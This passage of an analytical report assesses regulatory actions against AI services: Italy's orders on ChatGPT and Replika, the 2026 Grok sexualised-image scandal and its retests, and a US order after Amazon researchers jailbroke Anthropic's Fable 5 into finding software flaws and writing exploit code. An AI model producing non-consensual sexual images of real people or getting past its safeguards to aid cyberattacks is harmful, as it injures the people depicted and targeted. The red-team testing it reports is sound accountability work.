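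| Stop using the contract with users as the legal basis for training | Relied on its "legitimate interest" instead | Legal basis | Users covered by EU law |
| Let users keep their own chats out of training | Provided a form and a switch | Data handling | Users in Europe and, for the switch, elsewhere |
| Add an age gate based on the age users declare | Asked for a date of birth or a declaration of age | Interface | Italy at least |
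| Plan an age-verification system by 31 May and run it by 30 September | Hired the age-checking company Yoti | Access control | Italy only |
| Run a media campaign, agreed with the Garante, by 15 May | Ran newspaper notices without agreement | Publicity | Italy |

Most of these changes were new text, links and forms, which a company can produce in the 17 days between the conditions and the return. Chan (2023) reported in *ChatGPT is back in Italy after OpenAI met regulators' privacy demands* that OpenAI said it had "addressed or clarified" the issues, and that the new web pages it sent to journalists were in English. The British law firm Lewis Silkin (2023) tried the objection form and found that the link worked, but could not tell whether anything happened inside the system afterwards.

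None of the conditions required OpenAI to retrain a model. The closest was the demand for correction, which OpenAI could not fully meet. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Italy's Data Protection Agency Lifts Ban on ChatGPT*, the company said that correcting inaccuracies was technically impossible at the time. It later told the Garante that it tried to correct errors with further training where it could, and otherwise blocked the person's information from appearing in answers. When somebody asked for deletion, OpenAI filtered the data out of answers and left it out of training for future models, which protected people from the most visible harm but left the existing model unchanged.

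The Garante's condition on legal basis covered only training, and OpenAI stopped citing its contract with users as the basis for training. Davis Wright Tremaine also thought OpenAI had not fully accepted this condition, because the company still cited the contract for some other processing. OpenAI more clearly fell short on the age gate. The Garante had asked for one that excluded minors, but it let the service return with a gate that turned away only children under 13 and admitted teenagers who said a parent had agreed.

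### Age checks and the campaign after the service was back

Two demands fell due after ChatGPT had returned, so they test whether a company keeps complying once it has its users back. One was for an information campaign. OpenAI's consisted of a newspaper interview with its chief technology officer, notices in the print editions of two newspapers on a single day, a web page and a planned video. The Garante had also required radio and television, and wanted to approve the content beforehand. After it objected strongly, OpenAI offered to arrange broadcasts. In June the Garante replied that the proposals still fell short of its expectations. OpenAI later blamed a misunderstanding and pointed out that it had no marketing department.

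OpenAI did more about age verification. In May it proposed several methods, including Italy's public digital identity system, and the Garante left the choice to the company. On 29 September, one day before the deadline, OpenAI said it had chosen Yoti. After a short trial it settled on three methods. Users could take a selfie from which software estimated their age, scan an identity document, or use a credit card in their own name. Yoti told OpenAI only whether the person had passed.

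The Yoti system was a much stronger barrier than the age gate, but it was still imperfect. OpenAI put the selfie method's error at 1.79 years, which could easily place a 12-year-old above the minimum age of 13. Chiara (2025), in *Italian DPA Fines OpenAI for GDPR Non-Compliance*, notes that the Garante never assessed the system. Without a count of underage users before and after, nobody can say how many children it kept out. OpenAI's own assessment of the system in November 2023 covered only users in Italy, so children elsewhere got no benefit from it.

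The timing of OpenAI's later, worldwide age checks suggests that lawsuits and political pressure in the United States mattered far more than the Italian order, though the order may have given OpenAI useful experience. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued the company. Three weeks later OpenAI announced a system to predict whether a user is under 18, which it began introducing in January 2026. The system uses signals such as how long an account has existed and when the person uses it. OpenAI applies stricter content rules to accounts that the system classifies as belonging to minors, and adults misclassified as minors can prove their age with a selfie or an identity document.

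### How much the Italian order caused

Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) credits the Garante with forcing concrete changes to a product that hundreds of millions of people used. It adds that OpenAI and other companies would not have voluntarily set up a European presence or published a separate European privacy policy. The claim about a European presence is too strong for OpenAI, which formed its Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, six days before the order. OpenAI's lawyers had also begun work on the legal assessment of training in January, and since February users had been able to fill in a form to keep their chats out of training.

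The evidence that the order caused a change is much stronger for the non-user opt-out. At a hearing in April 2024, OpenAI confirmed that people who did not use ChatGPT originally had no way to opt out of training, and that it added one after the Garante stepped in. The Yoti age checks are also fairly easy to attribute to the order, because they matched a demand from the Garante and existed only in Italy. OpenAI nevertheless described its compliance with both age demands as voluntary, and argued that neither Italian nor European law required age verification.

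The setting that lets users keep their chats out of training is harder to attribute to Italy's order. OpenAI announced it for ChatGPT users everywhere on 25 April 2023, three days before the service returned to Italy. OpenAI could have planned it for other reasons, particularly because business customers worried about secrets, in which case the order might have affected only the date.

Some of the improvements outlived the order. In its 2024 decision, the Garante counted the clearer privacy notices as a mitigating factor, citing a version that took effect in February 2024. OpenAI told the regulator that measures introduced after the order had become part of how the company worked. OpenAI was asking for leniency, so it had a reason to say this, but it would also gain little from making its privacy policy less informative.

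False statements about real people were harder to fix. More than 18 months after the order, the Garante said the legal question of inaccurate output was far from resolved and treated the violation as continuing. OpenAI cited a November 2023 study in which ChatGPT had one of the lowest rates of invented answers among the main services, but neither side compared ChatGPT's false statements about people before and after the order.

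People in Italy gained better information and some control over their data, but lost access to ChatGPT for about four weeks. Some quickly got around the block. People elsewhere in Europe gained much of the same control without losing access. The improvement in privacy rights lasted, but there is no measured improvement in the model's accuracy to weigh against the loss of access.

### The fine and its annulment

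The Garante published its final decision in December 2024. It fined OpenAI €15 million, which Chiara puts at 1.58% of the company's 2023 worldwide turnover, and ordered a new six-month information campaign. It found that OpenAI had failed to report the breach to the Garante, identify a legal basis for training before launch, inform people properly, verify ages and carry out the original campaign. Apart from the one about the campaign, these findings concerned ChatGPT as it stood on or before 30 March 2023, so the investigation did not test whether the later changes worked.

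OpenAI appealed, and on 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision, including the campaign. It held that the Garante was no longer the right regulator to decide the case. The court did not rule on whether OpenAI had broken the law.

The reason is a European rule called the one-stop shop. A company with no base in the EU can face separate action from every national data-protection regulator. Once it has a base there, that country's regulator leads cross-border cases. The Garante formally opened its case for penalties on 26 January 2024. Twenty days later the Irish regulator recognised OpenAI's subsidiary as its European base, and the Garante issued its decision in November 2024.

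The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches that had ended before the Irish base existed, and it sent Ireland only the continuing ones. The two sides disagreed about a 2019 opinion from the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national regulators together. According to the opinion, pending cases should move when a company establishes a European base, and the issue arises "mainly" with continuing breaches. The court reasoned that "mainly" does not mean "only". It also thought that a regulator should not have to determine the type of breach before it is clear whether it has the power to decide the case.

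*Establish, Then Escape?*, a critique of the judgment, disputes this reasoning. It argues that a lead regulator's power comes from the company's base in its country, and OpenAI had no such base when it launched ChatGPT. Ireland may therefore be unable to punish what happened before February 2024, and after this judgment Italy can't either. In *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), the Italian law firm ADVANT Nctm expects the allegations to pass to the Irish regulator. If the critique is right, a company under investigation could escape a fine by opening an office in another EU country before the regulator decides.

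The timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* (2026) lists no appeal or new decision after the annulment. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum, no other European data-protection authority had issued a final decision about ChatGPT's launch period by March 2026. OpenAI's main penalty was therefore the loss of its Italian service in April 2023, which happened before anyone had proved a violation and which the annulment did not undo.

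The judgment also allows for more emergency orders. The court noted that European law lets a national regulator take provisional measures for up to three months when it sees an urgent need to protect people, even if another country's regulator has the lead. A regulator in the Garante's position can therefore still stop a service quickly but has less power to punish the company afterwards, which favours quick changes over slow and expensive ones.

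### The unanswered question about training data

The order also did not settle whether OpenAI had the right to train its models on personal data from the internet. According to OpenAI, over 99% of the data used in the main stage of training came from public sources. Much of this text inevitably mentions people who have never used ChatGPT.

European law requires a legal basis for any use of personal data. Asking everyone mentioned on the public web for consent would be close to impossible, so OpenAI relies on legitimate interest, which allows a company to use data without asking first. Under the three-part test Chiara sets out, the company must have a lawful and clearly stated interest, it must need the data to pursue that interest, and the rights of the people concerned must not outweigh it. Someone who posted on a small forum in 2012 could reasonably say they never expected the post to train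 a chatbot. OpenAI could answer that it filters out many personal details and that the public benefits from better models.

The Garante did not choose between these arguments. Its April 2023 conditions let OpenAI rely on either consent or legitimate interest as its legal basis. In 2024 it found only that OpenAI could not prove it had chosen a legal basis before launch, since its earliest draft assessment dated from 24 February 2023. It left Ireland to decide the harder question of whether legitimate interest is good enough. The European Data Protection Board published general guidance in December 2024, but the answer still depends on the details of each model.

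An adverse ruling on OpenAI's legal basis for using personal data in training could have changed the model most. If legitimate interest did not cover the data, an objection form would not be enough, and OpenAI might have had to leave the data out or retrain. Letting the company choose its legal basis restored service to Italians within weeks, but it also allowed OpenAI to return without defending how it built its models.

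### Replika

The Garante's order of 2 February 2023 against Replika concerned a more immediate danger than its order against ChatGPT. The app, whose chatbots act as friends or romantic partners, could send sexual messages to children, and it had no way to block even users who said they were underage. The regulator also worried about emotionally fragile adults, because the developer, Luka, promoted the app as a way to improve people's mood.

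In the same month, Replika's chatbots stopped taking part in erotic role-play, which had been available to paying users. The change applied far beyond Italy, and Luka did not warn its customers. Many described their companion as suddenly cold or as a different person, and moderators of a Replika forum on Reddit posted links to suicide-prevention services.

In *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI*, Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues found that users saw the change as a break in their companion's identity. Those who felt this more strongly were more likely to mourn the loss and to value the new version less. In further work, users of AI companions reported feeling closer to their companion than to their best human friend. These results show that removing a feature can hurt the vulnerable adults whom a regulator wants to protect, particularly when it happens overnight.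 It's unclear from them how common such distress was, because people who post about Replika or volunteer for a study of it are probably more attached than the average user.

It is unclear whether the order caused the removal. Luka's chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, told Reuters that the removal had nothing to do with the Italian decision and that the company wanted to set its own safety standards. The timing is unlikely to be a complete coincidence, but Luka also knew about the press reports that had prompted the Garante to act. In March 2023, Luka restored erotic role-play for people who had joined before 1 February, the day before the order. That date fits Kuyda's account slightly better, though it may have been just a convenient cutoff.

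Restoring the feature also undid part of the protection, because any child who already had a paid account could use the feature again. Adults who joined later still had no access. A working age check would have let most adults use it.

In June 2023 the Garante agreed to suspend the Replika order on conditions that included an age gate. Unlike in the ChatGPT case, it later examined what the company had built. In April 2025 it fined Luka €5 million, mainly for failings that existed when it issued the order, including the lack of any age verification. By then, more than two years after the order, Luka had an age check, but the Garante's technical checks found it still deficient in several respects.

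Of all the evidence in the two Italian cases, these checks came closest to testing whether the hazard remained after the order. They covered how the age system worked, but not how many children got through it or what the chatbot then said to them. On that evidence, the age gate looks like superficial compliance. Restricting sexual content probably did more to protect children who joined later, but the Garante had not demanded it, Luka denied that the order was the reason, and Luka lifted the restriction for existing customers within about two months.

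## Did the promised safeguards work? The 2026 actions against Grok

Several research groups and newsrooms counted or tested the images Grok produced as its maker restricted it. They found that the images Grok posted publicly on X improved a lot, while those from its own app and website improved much less. Nobody made a similar before-and-after comparison of ChatGPT or Replika for the Italian orders.

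### What Grok's image tools allowed

In summer 2025 xAI, which also owns X, released an image generator with a "spicy mode" for adult content, according to Desmarais's *Elon Musk’s Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (2026). In December xAI added a tool for editing photos on X. A user could reply to someone's photo, tag Grok's account and ask for a change, and Grok would post the altered photo in the same public thread.

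*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) points out that Grok reduced the process of making and publishing a fake sexual image of someone from four steps to one. Previously, a person had to find a tool, upload a photo, generate the picture in private and then publish it elsewhere.

Use of Grok rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared a picture it had made of him in a bikini. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before, according to the New York Times article *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026). The newspaper used one AI model to look for women in 525,000 of the images and another to judge whether the images were sexual, and staff checked a selection by hand. It estimated that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million,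 were sexualised images of women.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a research and campaign group, made a higher estimate of about three million sexualised images over 11 days. It classed 65% of a random sample of 20,000 images as sexualised, counting images of men and children as well as women, and of anyone in underwear or swimwear. The sample contained 101 sexualised images of children, from which CCDH estimated a total of more than 23,000. Because that estimate rests on only 101 images, sampling error alone means the true number could be anywhere between about 19,000 and 28,000.

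A separate 24-hour count by the researcher Genevieve Oh found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). That is roughly 160,000 a day, broadly in line with the New York Times estimate, which averages 200,000. None of these totals separates out images of people who had agreed to the picture or who did not exist.

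X may have had a commercial reason to hesitate. On 6 January its head of product, Nikita Bier, said engagement was the highest in the company's history, though he did not mention the images.

### The restrictions, the blocks and the return of service

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 3–5 January | Malaysia's regulator sends X a notice; the British regulator Ofcom contacts X urgently |
| 8 January | X limits Grok's image tools on X to paying users; Malaysia sends a second notice |
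| 10 January | Indonesia blocks Grok |
| 11 January | Malaysia blocks Grok |
| 12 January | Ofcom opens a formal investigation |
| 14 January | X announces technical limits on editing pictures of real people |
| 16 January | The Philippines blocks Grok |
| 21 January | The Philippines restores access |
| 23 January | Malaysia restores access |
| 26 January | The European Commission opens an investigation |
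| About 1 February | Indonesia restores access |

The payment rule of 8 January greatly reduced the number of images, but it only limited who could make them. Futurism noted that subscribers could still use Grok to undress people in images, and that Grok's website still did this for free. Fontana and colleagues cite Lefkowitz (2026), who audited 43 incidents and argued that X was now earning money from the feature without having dealt with the risk.

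The technical limits of 14 January went further. X said it would no longer let anyone use Grok's account to produce "images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis". It also promised more restrictions in places where such content is illegal, but did not name them. As Conger and colleagues reported, the limits did not cover Grok's app or website.

Indonesia allowed Grok back after receiving a written commitment, Malaysia after a meeting with X, and the Philippines after a technical assessment and promises of safety fixes. None of the reported conditions set a maximum rate at which Grok could produce abusive images, so X had no agreed standard to meet.

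### What the retests found in January

AI Forensics, a European non-profit, has the clearest figures from before and after the first restrictions. Its first report, Bouchaud's *Grok Unleashed* (2026), found that 53% of 20,000 images generated by Grok's account between 25 December and 1 January contained people in minimal attire. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) put the share below 10% on 13–14 January. Grok was also posting far fewer images by then, so the number of images showing people in minimal attire had probably fallen by well over four-fifths from its early-January peak.

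Much of that fall seems to have come before X announced its technical limits. A payment rule reduces the number of images but would not obviously reduce the share that are sexual. So X had probably begun to filter requests before the announcement, although the craze may also have been fading.

The same update found that Grok's website and app produced much more explicit images than Grok did on X, including full nudity and sexual acts. On 19 January, AI Forensics was still finding pictures of people it suspected were minors, made with xAI's image and video tool, Grok Imagine, and it reported the pictures to the French authorities. Desmarais adds that AI Forensics examined 2,000 user conversations that day and found nudity or sexual activity in an "overwhelming" majority. That result describes what people were using the tool for, but not how often Grok refused requests or how many of the people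 shown were real.

Nine Reuters reporters in the United States and Britain tested how often Grok refused. They uploaded clothed photographs of themselves and each other, and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions while pretending the person had not agreed. Between 14 and 16 January, Grok produced such images for 45 of 55 prompts, according to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. In 31 of the 45 cases, the reporters had also told Grok the person was particularly vulnerable.

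In a second round on 27 and 28 January, Grok produced sexualised images for 29 of 43 prompts, or 67%, down from 82% in the first. With samples this small, a gap of that size would appear by chance about one time in ten. When Grok produced nothing usable, it often gave a generic error or a picture of somebody else. It described the request as inappropriate in only seven cases.

The reporters also tried the same or nearly the same prompts on ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and got no images. Grok's competitors already had safeguards that stopped these requests, so on this evidence xAI could have done much more within days but chose not to.

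In the Reuters test, reporters picked prompts that they thought might succeed or fail in revealing ways, so 82% is not the rate for ordinary users. They also worked from countries that had not blocked Grok, so the test would have missed any stricter rules X applied in Indonesia or Malaysia.

Other checks suggest that the new filters fairly closely followed the public complaints, most of which concerned women in bikinis. Conger and colleagues found that by 22 January Grok's account largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. According to Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men*, a reporter at The Verge found that Grok readily undressed him in his own photographs, free of charge, on the app, X's chatbot page and the website, which did not require an account. This is one person's experience,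 but a filter designed around the harm rather than the most notorious request should have caught it.

In a test on 20 January that went better for xAI, Grok refused Euronews's request for a sexual image and said xAI had blocked such content. This was a single prompt, and a chatbot's description of its own limits is weak evidence that those limits work.

X was also slow to remove images Grok had already made. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible on X, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Even after X removed a post, anyone with the direct URL could still open the image.

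Some of this evidence was public before the blocks ended. AI Forensics published its warning about the app and website on 20 January, a day before the Philippines restored access and three days before Malaysia did. Reuters published its results in early February, just after Indonesia lifted its block. A regulator that had tried a few dozen prompts on the website could have found the gap and made closing it a condition of lifting the block.

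### Whether the improvement lasted

The largest study covers 19 February to 27 March, well after the technical limits were introduced and service returned. Fontana and colleagues, at Delft University of Technology, collected about two million public Grok conversations on X and examined the 50,041 in which Grok had made an image that they could still retrieve. An AI model flagged 2,643 conversations in which a user seemed to have requested and received a sexualised image of a real person. A human reviewer confirmed 1,526 of them, which is 3.05% of the conversations examined. In 57 of the confirmed cases, the user claimed to be the person in the picture. Excluding those cases lowers the share to 2.94%.

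This 3% and CCDH's 65% measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't mean the problem had shrunk by a factor of 20. CCDH counted every image that looked sexual, while the Delft study counted only cases where a user explicitly asked for such an image and Grok complied. The Delft data also start six weeks after the payment rule, so they can't show how much the rate had changed.

The true rate may be somewhat higher than 3%. To check what the model had missed, the researchers looked at only 100 of the roughly 47,400 conversations it had not flagged. If the model had missed 1% of all the unflagged conversations, there would be about 470 more cases, and the rate would be 4%.

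The study does show that the abuse continued throughout the five weeks, and on one day it exceeded 6% of image conversations. About 81% of the people targeted looked feminine. Private individuals made up nearly a quarter, although the software that sorted people into categories such as celebrities and politicians was right only about half the time.

The researchers found 839 people behind the 1,526 cases, and the nine most active accounted for about a fifth of the cases. X had restricted image-making through Grok's account to subscribers, so it presumably had payment details for these users. Suspending those nine users' accounts would have been an easy way to stop around 300 of the images in the sample, at least until the users opened new ones.

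Later checks found the same problem but did not measure how often it occurred. An NBC News review found dozens of such images publicly shared on X within a month, and users had discovered ways around the limits, according to NewsX. Months after xAI's pledge, WIRED looked at hundreds of public links to Grok Imagine creations and found that dozens led to sexualised images or videos, some made without the subject's consent, Social Media Today reported. People who share links publicly are not typical users, so these numbers show only that the website could still produce such images.

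On X, the restrictions brought a real reduction that had not obviously reversed by the end of March. Compliance on the website and app looks more superficial, because xAI could point to its new limits while users could get round most of them by opening a different page. Outsiders also had trouble checking. In late 2025 the Delft group asked X for data under an EU law that gives researchers access, and X refused. The group collected its sample through accounts that probably broke X's rules.

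### The slower investigations

The formal investigations have taken far longer than the blocks. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) was still open at its latest update on 14 October, with no finding against X. Before Ofcom can fine the company, it must publish a provisional decision and let X respond. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, Ofcom can also ask a court to order internet providers to block the site.

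The British investigation has nevertheless produced one clear change. Ofcom found that some pornography on X remained visible to users who had not proved they were adults. It told the company, which fixed the fault immediately without being blocked or fined. But the fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok, and after the repair Ofcom dropped that part of the case to concentrate on illegal content.

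Ofcom's powers also have a gap over the standalone Grok service, where the remaining problem is worst. British law covers illegal images shared on X but does not let Ofcom investigate the standalone service for creating them, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*.

The European Commission is investigating X under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that the case was still undecided on 3 December 2026. X had filed three annual risk reports, but none assessed Grok, and one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X should have assessed Grok because it is either part of X or closely related to it. If the Commission agrees,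 it could find X at fault for the missing assessment without proving how many images Grok made.

An earlier European case suggests a decision could be a long way off. In late 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million after a two-year investigation, mainly over blue account checkmarks that regulators considered deceptive. X is challenging the fine in court, and in September 2026 the US Justice Department applied to support X (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). A Grok investigation of the same length would end in early 2028, and the Commission could expect American opposition to any penalty.

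Other authorities used informal pressure and formal inquiries. On 2 January, India's technology ministry gave X 72 hours to report what it was doing about the images, and later that month Brazilian authorities urged the company to stop them. California's attorney general opened an investigation on 14 January and sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter two days later. Ireland's data-protection regulator, the lead regulator for X's use of Europeans' personal data, opened an inquiry in February.

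### Which pressure did most

The blocks can't have caused the payment rule, because X introduced it two days before Indonesia acted. By then X had heard from Malaysia, India and Ofcom, and newspapers around the world were covering the images. Fortune (2026) reported that Liz Kendall, Britain's technology secretary, had called them "absolutely appalling".

The technical limits of 14 January came three or four days after Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, so those blocks may have contributed. But the limits also came two days after Ofcom opened its investigation. Ofcom could fine the company up to a tenth of its worldwide revenue and seek a British block on X as a whole, a much greater threat than the loss of Grok in two countries. The Philippine block came too late to have caused the limits.

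xAI restricted Grok's public posts on X but not its website or app. Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok itself, so if their orders had been the main reason for the change, xAI would probably have restricted all three. Journalists were counting the public posts and British law covered them, so publicity and the British investigation seem to explain the change better than the blocks do. This argument is weaker if the unnamed countries where X promised extra limits included Indonesia and Malaysia.

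Apple and Google could have put more pressure on xAI than any of the three governments that blocked Grok, because removing X and Grok from their app stores would have cut off new downloads in many countries at once. Three US senators asked them to do this on 9 January. The apps were still available when X announced its technical limits. The possibility of removal may have worried xAI, but it did not persuade the company to fix the app.

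Publicity and the investigations probably did more than the blocks to change Grok on X. The blocks may have helped indirectly, by showing larger governments that cutting off an AI service was possible and by making those governments' threats more believable. Most directly, the blocks got X to meet officials and make written promises, but this happened after the main changes to Grok.

### The European ban on nudification apps

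The scandal also led to a European ban on AI "nudification" tools. Lawmakers added it during negotiations over the Digital Omnibus, a package the Commission had proposed in November 2025, before the flood of images began, largely to simplify and delay parts of the EU's AI Act. AI Forensics had sent lawmakers recommendations in its January update. The ban applies from 2 December 2026 and also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The same package postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 and August 2028.

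The ban could close a gap left by the January actions, because it covers the AI system, not just what people post on a social network. It should therefore apply to Grok's website and app as well as its account on X. It also covers every company that offers such a tool in the EU, so a firm that adds safeguards need not lose customers to a rival that doesn't.

How much it helps will depend partly on what regulators count as an intimate image. A company could block every nude image and still allow much of the abuse. In the Delft study, 42% of the abusive requests asked Grok to remove clothing or expose more of the body, but many others asked for a sexualised costume, see-through fabric or a suggestive pose. Reuters avoided asking for nudity, and most of its prompts still produced humiliating pictures.

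Some evidence also suggests that people determined to make these images are hard to stop by law. Fontana and colleagues cite a study by Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026) of three forums where people make such images, which found that a new American law had not reduced their activity. Grok's users were probably different, since many joined in because the tool was readily available. A ban that removes the tool from a popular app should reduce that casual abuse more than it reduces abuse by determined users.

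Vergnolle questions whether Europe needed another rule when it had not yet enforced the Digital Services Act against X. The objection has some force, because the Act already required X to assess and reduce these risks, and after more than ten months the Commission had not decided whether X had broken it. If cases under the new ban take as long, a company could keep a nudification tool running until the craze for it had passed before anyone made it stop.

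## Did the order address the real danger? The US action against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The harm in Grok's pictures was obvious, but in the American case of June 2026, the government and Anthropic disagreed about whether there was much harm to prevent. The order led Anthropic to block one reported way around Fable 5's safeguards. But the order's terms concerned users' nationality, which has little to do with jailbreaks. Officials seem to have been at least as worried about who could use Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards.

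### From the launch to the shutdown

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday 9 June. It had warned for months that its Mythos models could find and exploit flaws in important software. It therefore set up Fable 5, the public version, to pass certain questions about cybersecurity and biology to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026). A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government about the launch several times and that the government did not object.

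Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, tested Fable 5 that week. They got past its safeguards and had it identify several flaws in existing software. In one case it also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Amazon promptly told Anthropic.

According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), the government learned of the jailbreak almost by accident. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on Thursday 11 June during a call about something else. They encouraged him to raise it with the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the two spoke the same day. Jassy also told Bessent that the hacking abilities of all the leading labs' models were a concern, not only Anthropic's. At least five other companies called officials that evening and the next morning.

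The White House asked the National Security Agency (NSA) to help review the problem. WIRED reported in *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026) that the agency believed it was possible to remove Fable 5's guardrails, and that this prompted the restrictions.

Accounts of Friday 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration spoke with Anthropic for hours early that day, urging it to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. Washington time giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. Both models were still running when the Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., nearly three hours after that deadline. Users lost access by about 10 p.m.

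### How a rule about foreigners closed the models to everyone

Anthropic closed both models to everyone because it could not tell which users were foreign nationals, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had warned of criminal and civil penalties for breaking the licence rule. An email address or payment card doesn't show citizenship, and an IP address shows at most where somebody is. Anthropic already kept its models from foreign adversaries, but blocking access from a country doesn't identify a French engineer living in Seattle. The ban also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

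A nationality rule was a poor match for the reported weakness. A jailbreak works for anyone who knows it, so under the letter's terms an American criminal could have kept using this one. The jailbreak also does not easily explain why the order covered Mythos 5. That model already had fewer safeguards, and only vetted partners could use it, so a way around Fable 5's safeguards did not make it more dangerous.

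The rule makes more sense as a response to an older worry about foreign organisations using Mythos. In April, Anthropic had given the first Mythos model to 12 American companies, and then to about 40 more, so they could fix flaws in their software before attackers found them. Foreign companies and governments wanted access too, and the administration approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 others. One was a South Korean telecoms company that the administration suspected of ties to China. Other reports suggested it was SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it with China.

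The White House says it first threatened Anthropic with export controls over this company, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). A source close to Anthropic says Anthropic cut off the company's access without any such threat. The Post also reported that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Amazon's report may therefore have determined the order's timing more than its content.

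### What each side said

David Sacks publicly gave the administration's version the next day, saying that Anthropic had refused to fix the weakness or pull the model. Tom's Hardware reported that he also said the administration had issued the order "reluctantly" and wanted to lift it once Anthropic had patched the jailbreak.

Other officials complained mostly about Anthropic's attitude. *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) reports that they had heard its chief executive, Dario Amodei, compare the dangers of the technology to a nuclear bomb, and were baffled that he would not take the system down over a known weakness. One person familiar with the government's thinking said the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. A senior official accused Anthropic of "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin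 says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Several sources told Fox Business that the government had warned Anthropic that this launch would be the first test of a new executive order, issued on 2 June, which set up a voluntary scheme for testing the most advanced models before release.

One official gave a different purpose for the order, saying in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the models had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own security systems, which might take a few weeks. If that was the aim, Anthropic could not have met it with a patch.

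Anthropic says the government had explicitly approved the launch of Fable 5. Sources close to the company say that its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes, that the first call contained no details, and that the company never refused to fix anything. In its statement that night, Anthropic said the letter did not explain the security concern either, and that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It thought recalling models over such findings would "essentially halt" new releases by every leading lab. It also said the government should have the power to block unsafe models, through a fair process set out in law.

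The two accounts conflict less than their tone suggests. Anthropic left the models running past the deadline and said openly that it considered the weakness minor. It could hardly have trained and tested a new classifier in 90 minutes, so the government was in practice demanding that it withdraw the models. Anthropic could refuse to do that and still be willing to work on a fix, but officials who had asked for either a fix or a withdrawal may well have thought it was refusing both.

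### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

Anthropic's best evidence is a comparison with weaker models. It found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the flaws that Amazon reported Fable 5 had found. Every model Anthropic tested, including its own small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the one demonstration of an attack. If these results are right, the jailbreak gave an attacker nothing new.

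However, the comparison covers only the flaws in the report. Someone using the same technique on more difficult software might have found flaws that weaker models miss. According to Fox Business's account of the government's concerns, Amazon and five other companies found a workaround that unlocked the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos. Testers could settle the question by using the technique on Fable 5 to search software for flaws that only Mythos 5 can otherwise find, and counting how many it reveals. Anthropic's announcement describes no such test, and the public knows the NSA's view only from unnamed people who spoke to reporters.

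Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report and sided with Anthropic. Moussouris told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report. Her opinion is more useful than most outside opinions because she had seen the evidence, though only because Anthropic chose to share it with her.

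More than 100 security experts and company leaders asked the government to lift the order, according to AP's *Cybersecurity Execs Urge the Trump Administration to Ease Restrictions* (2026). They thought it could help America's adversaries more than hurt them. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, led the group. Edgard Capdevielle, chief executive of the security company Nozomi Networks, similarly told SC Media that attackers ignore the policies that bind defenders. Most of the signatories had presumably not read Amazon's report, so their letter is better evidence of what defenders need than of how serious the jailbreak was.

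Most defenders of the order were officials. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, took an unusual middle position for an outside commentator. In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, he thought the supposed jailbreak was just a routine request, but that Anthropic should still have taken Fable 5 down when the government asked. One practical reason to comply is that officials may have secret information that they can't explain in an afternoon. A voluntary pause of a few days would also have disrupted users less than the 19 days they lost. But if a company always complies, officials have no reason to produce evidence.

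The government also had some grounds for doubting Fable 5's safeguards before Amazon called. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the Washington security think tank CNAS, says Anthropic's launch documents reported that Britain's AI Security Institute had developed a jailbreak within hours. It worked in a single exchange, and within days the institute had extended it to longer tasks in which the model acts on its own. Anthropic says no tester found a universal jailbreak. That is compatible with the British result, which still shows that skilled attackers could make progress quickly.

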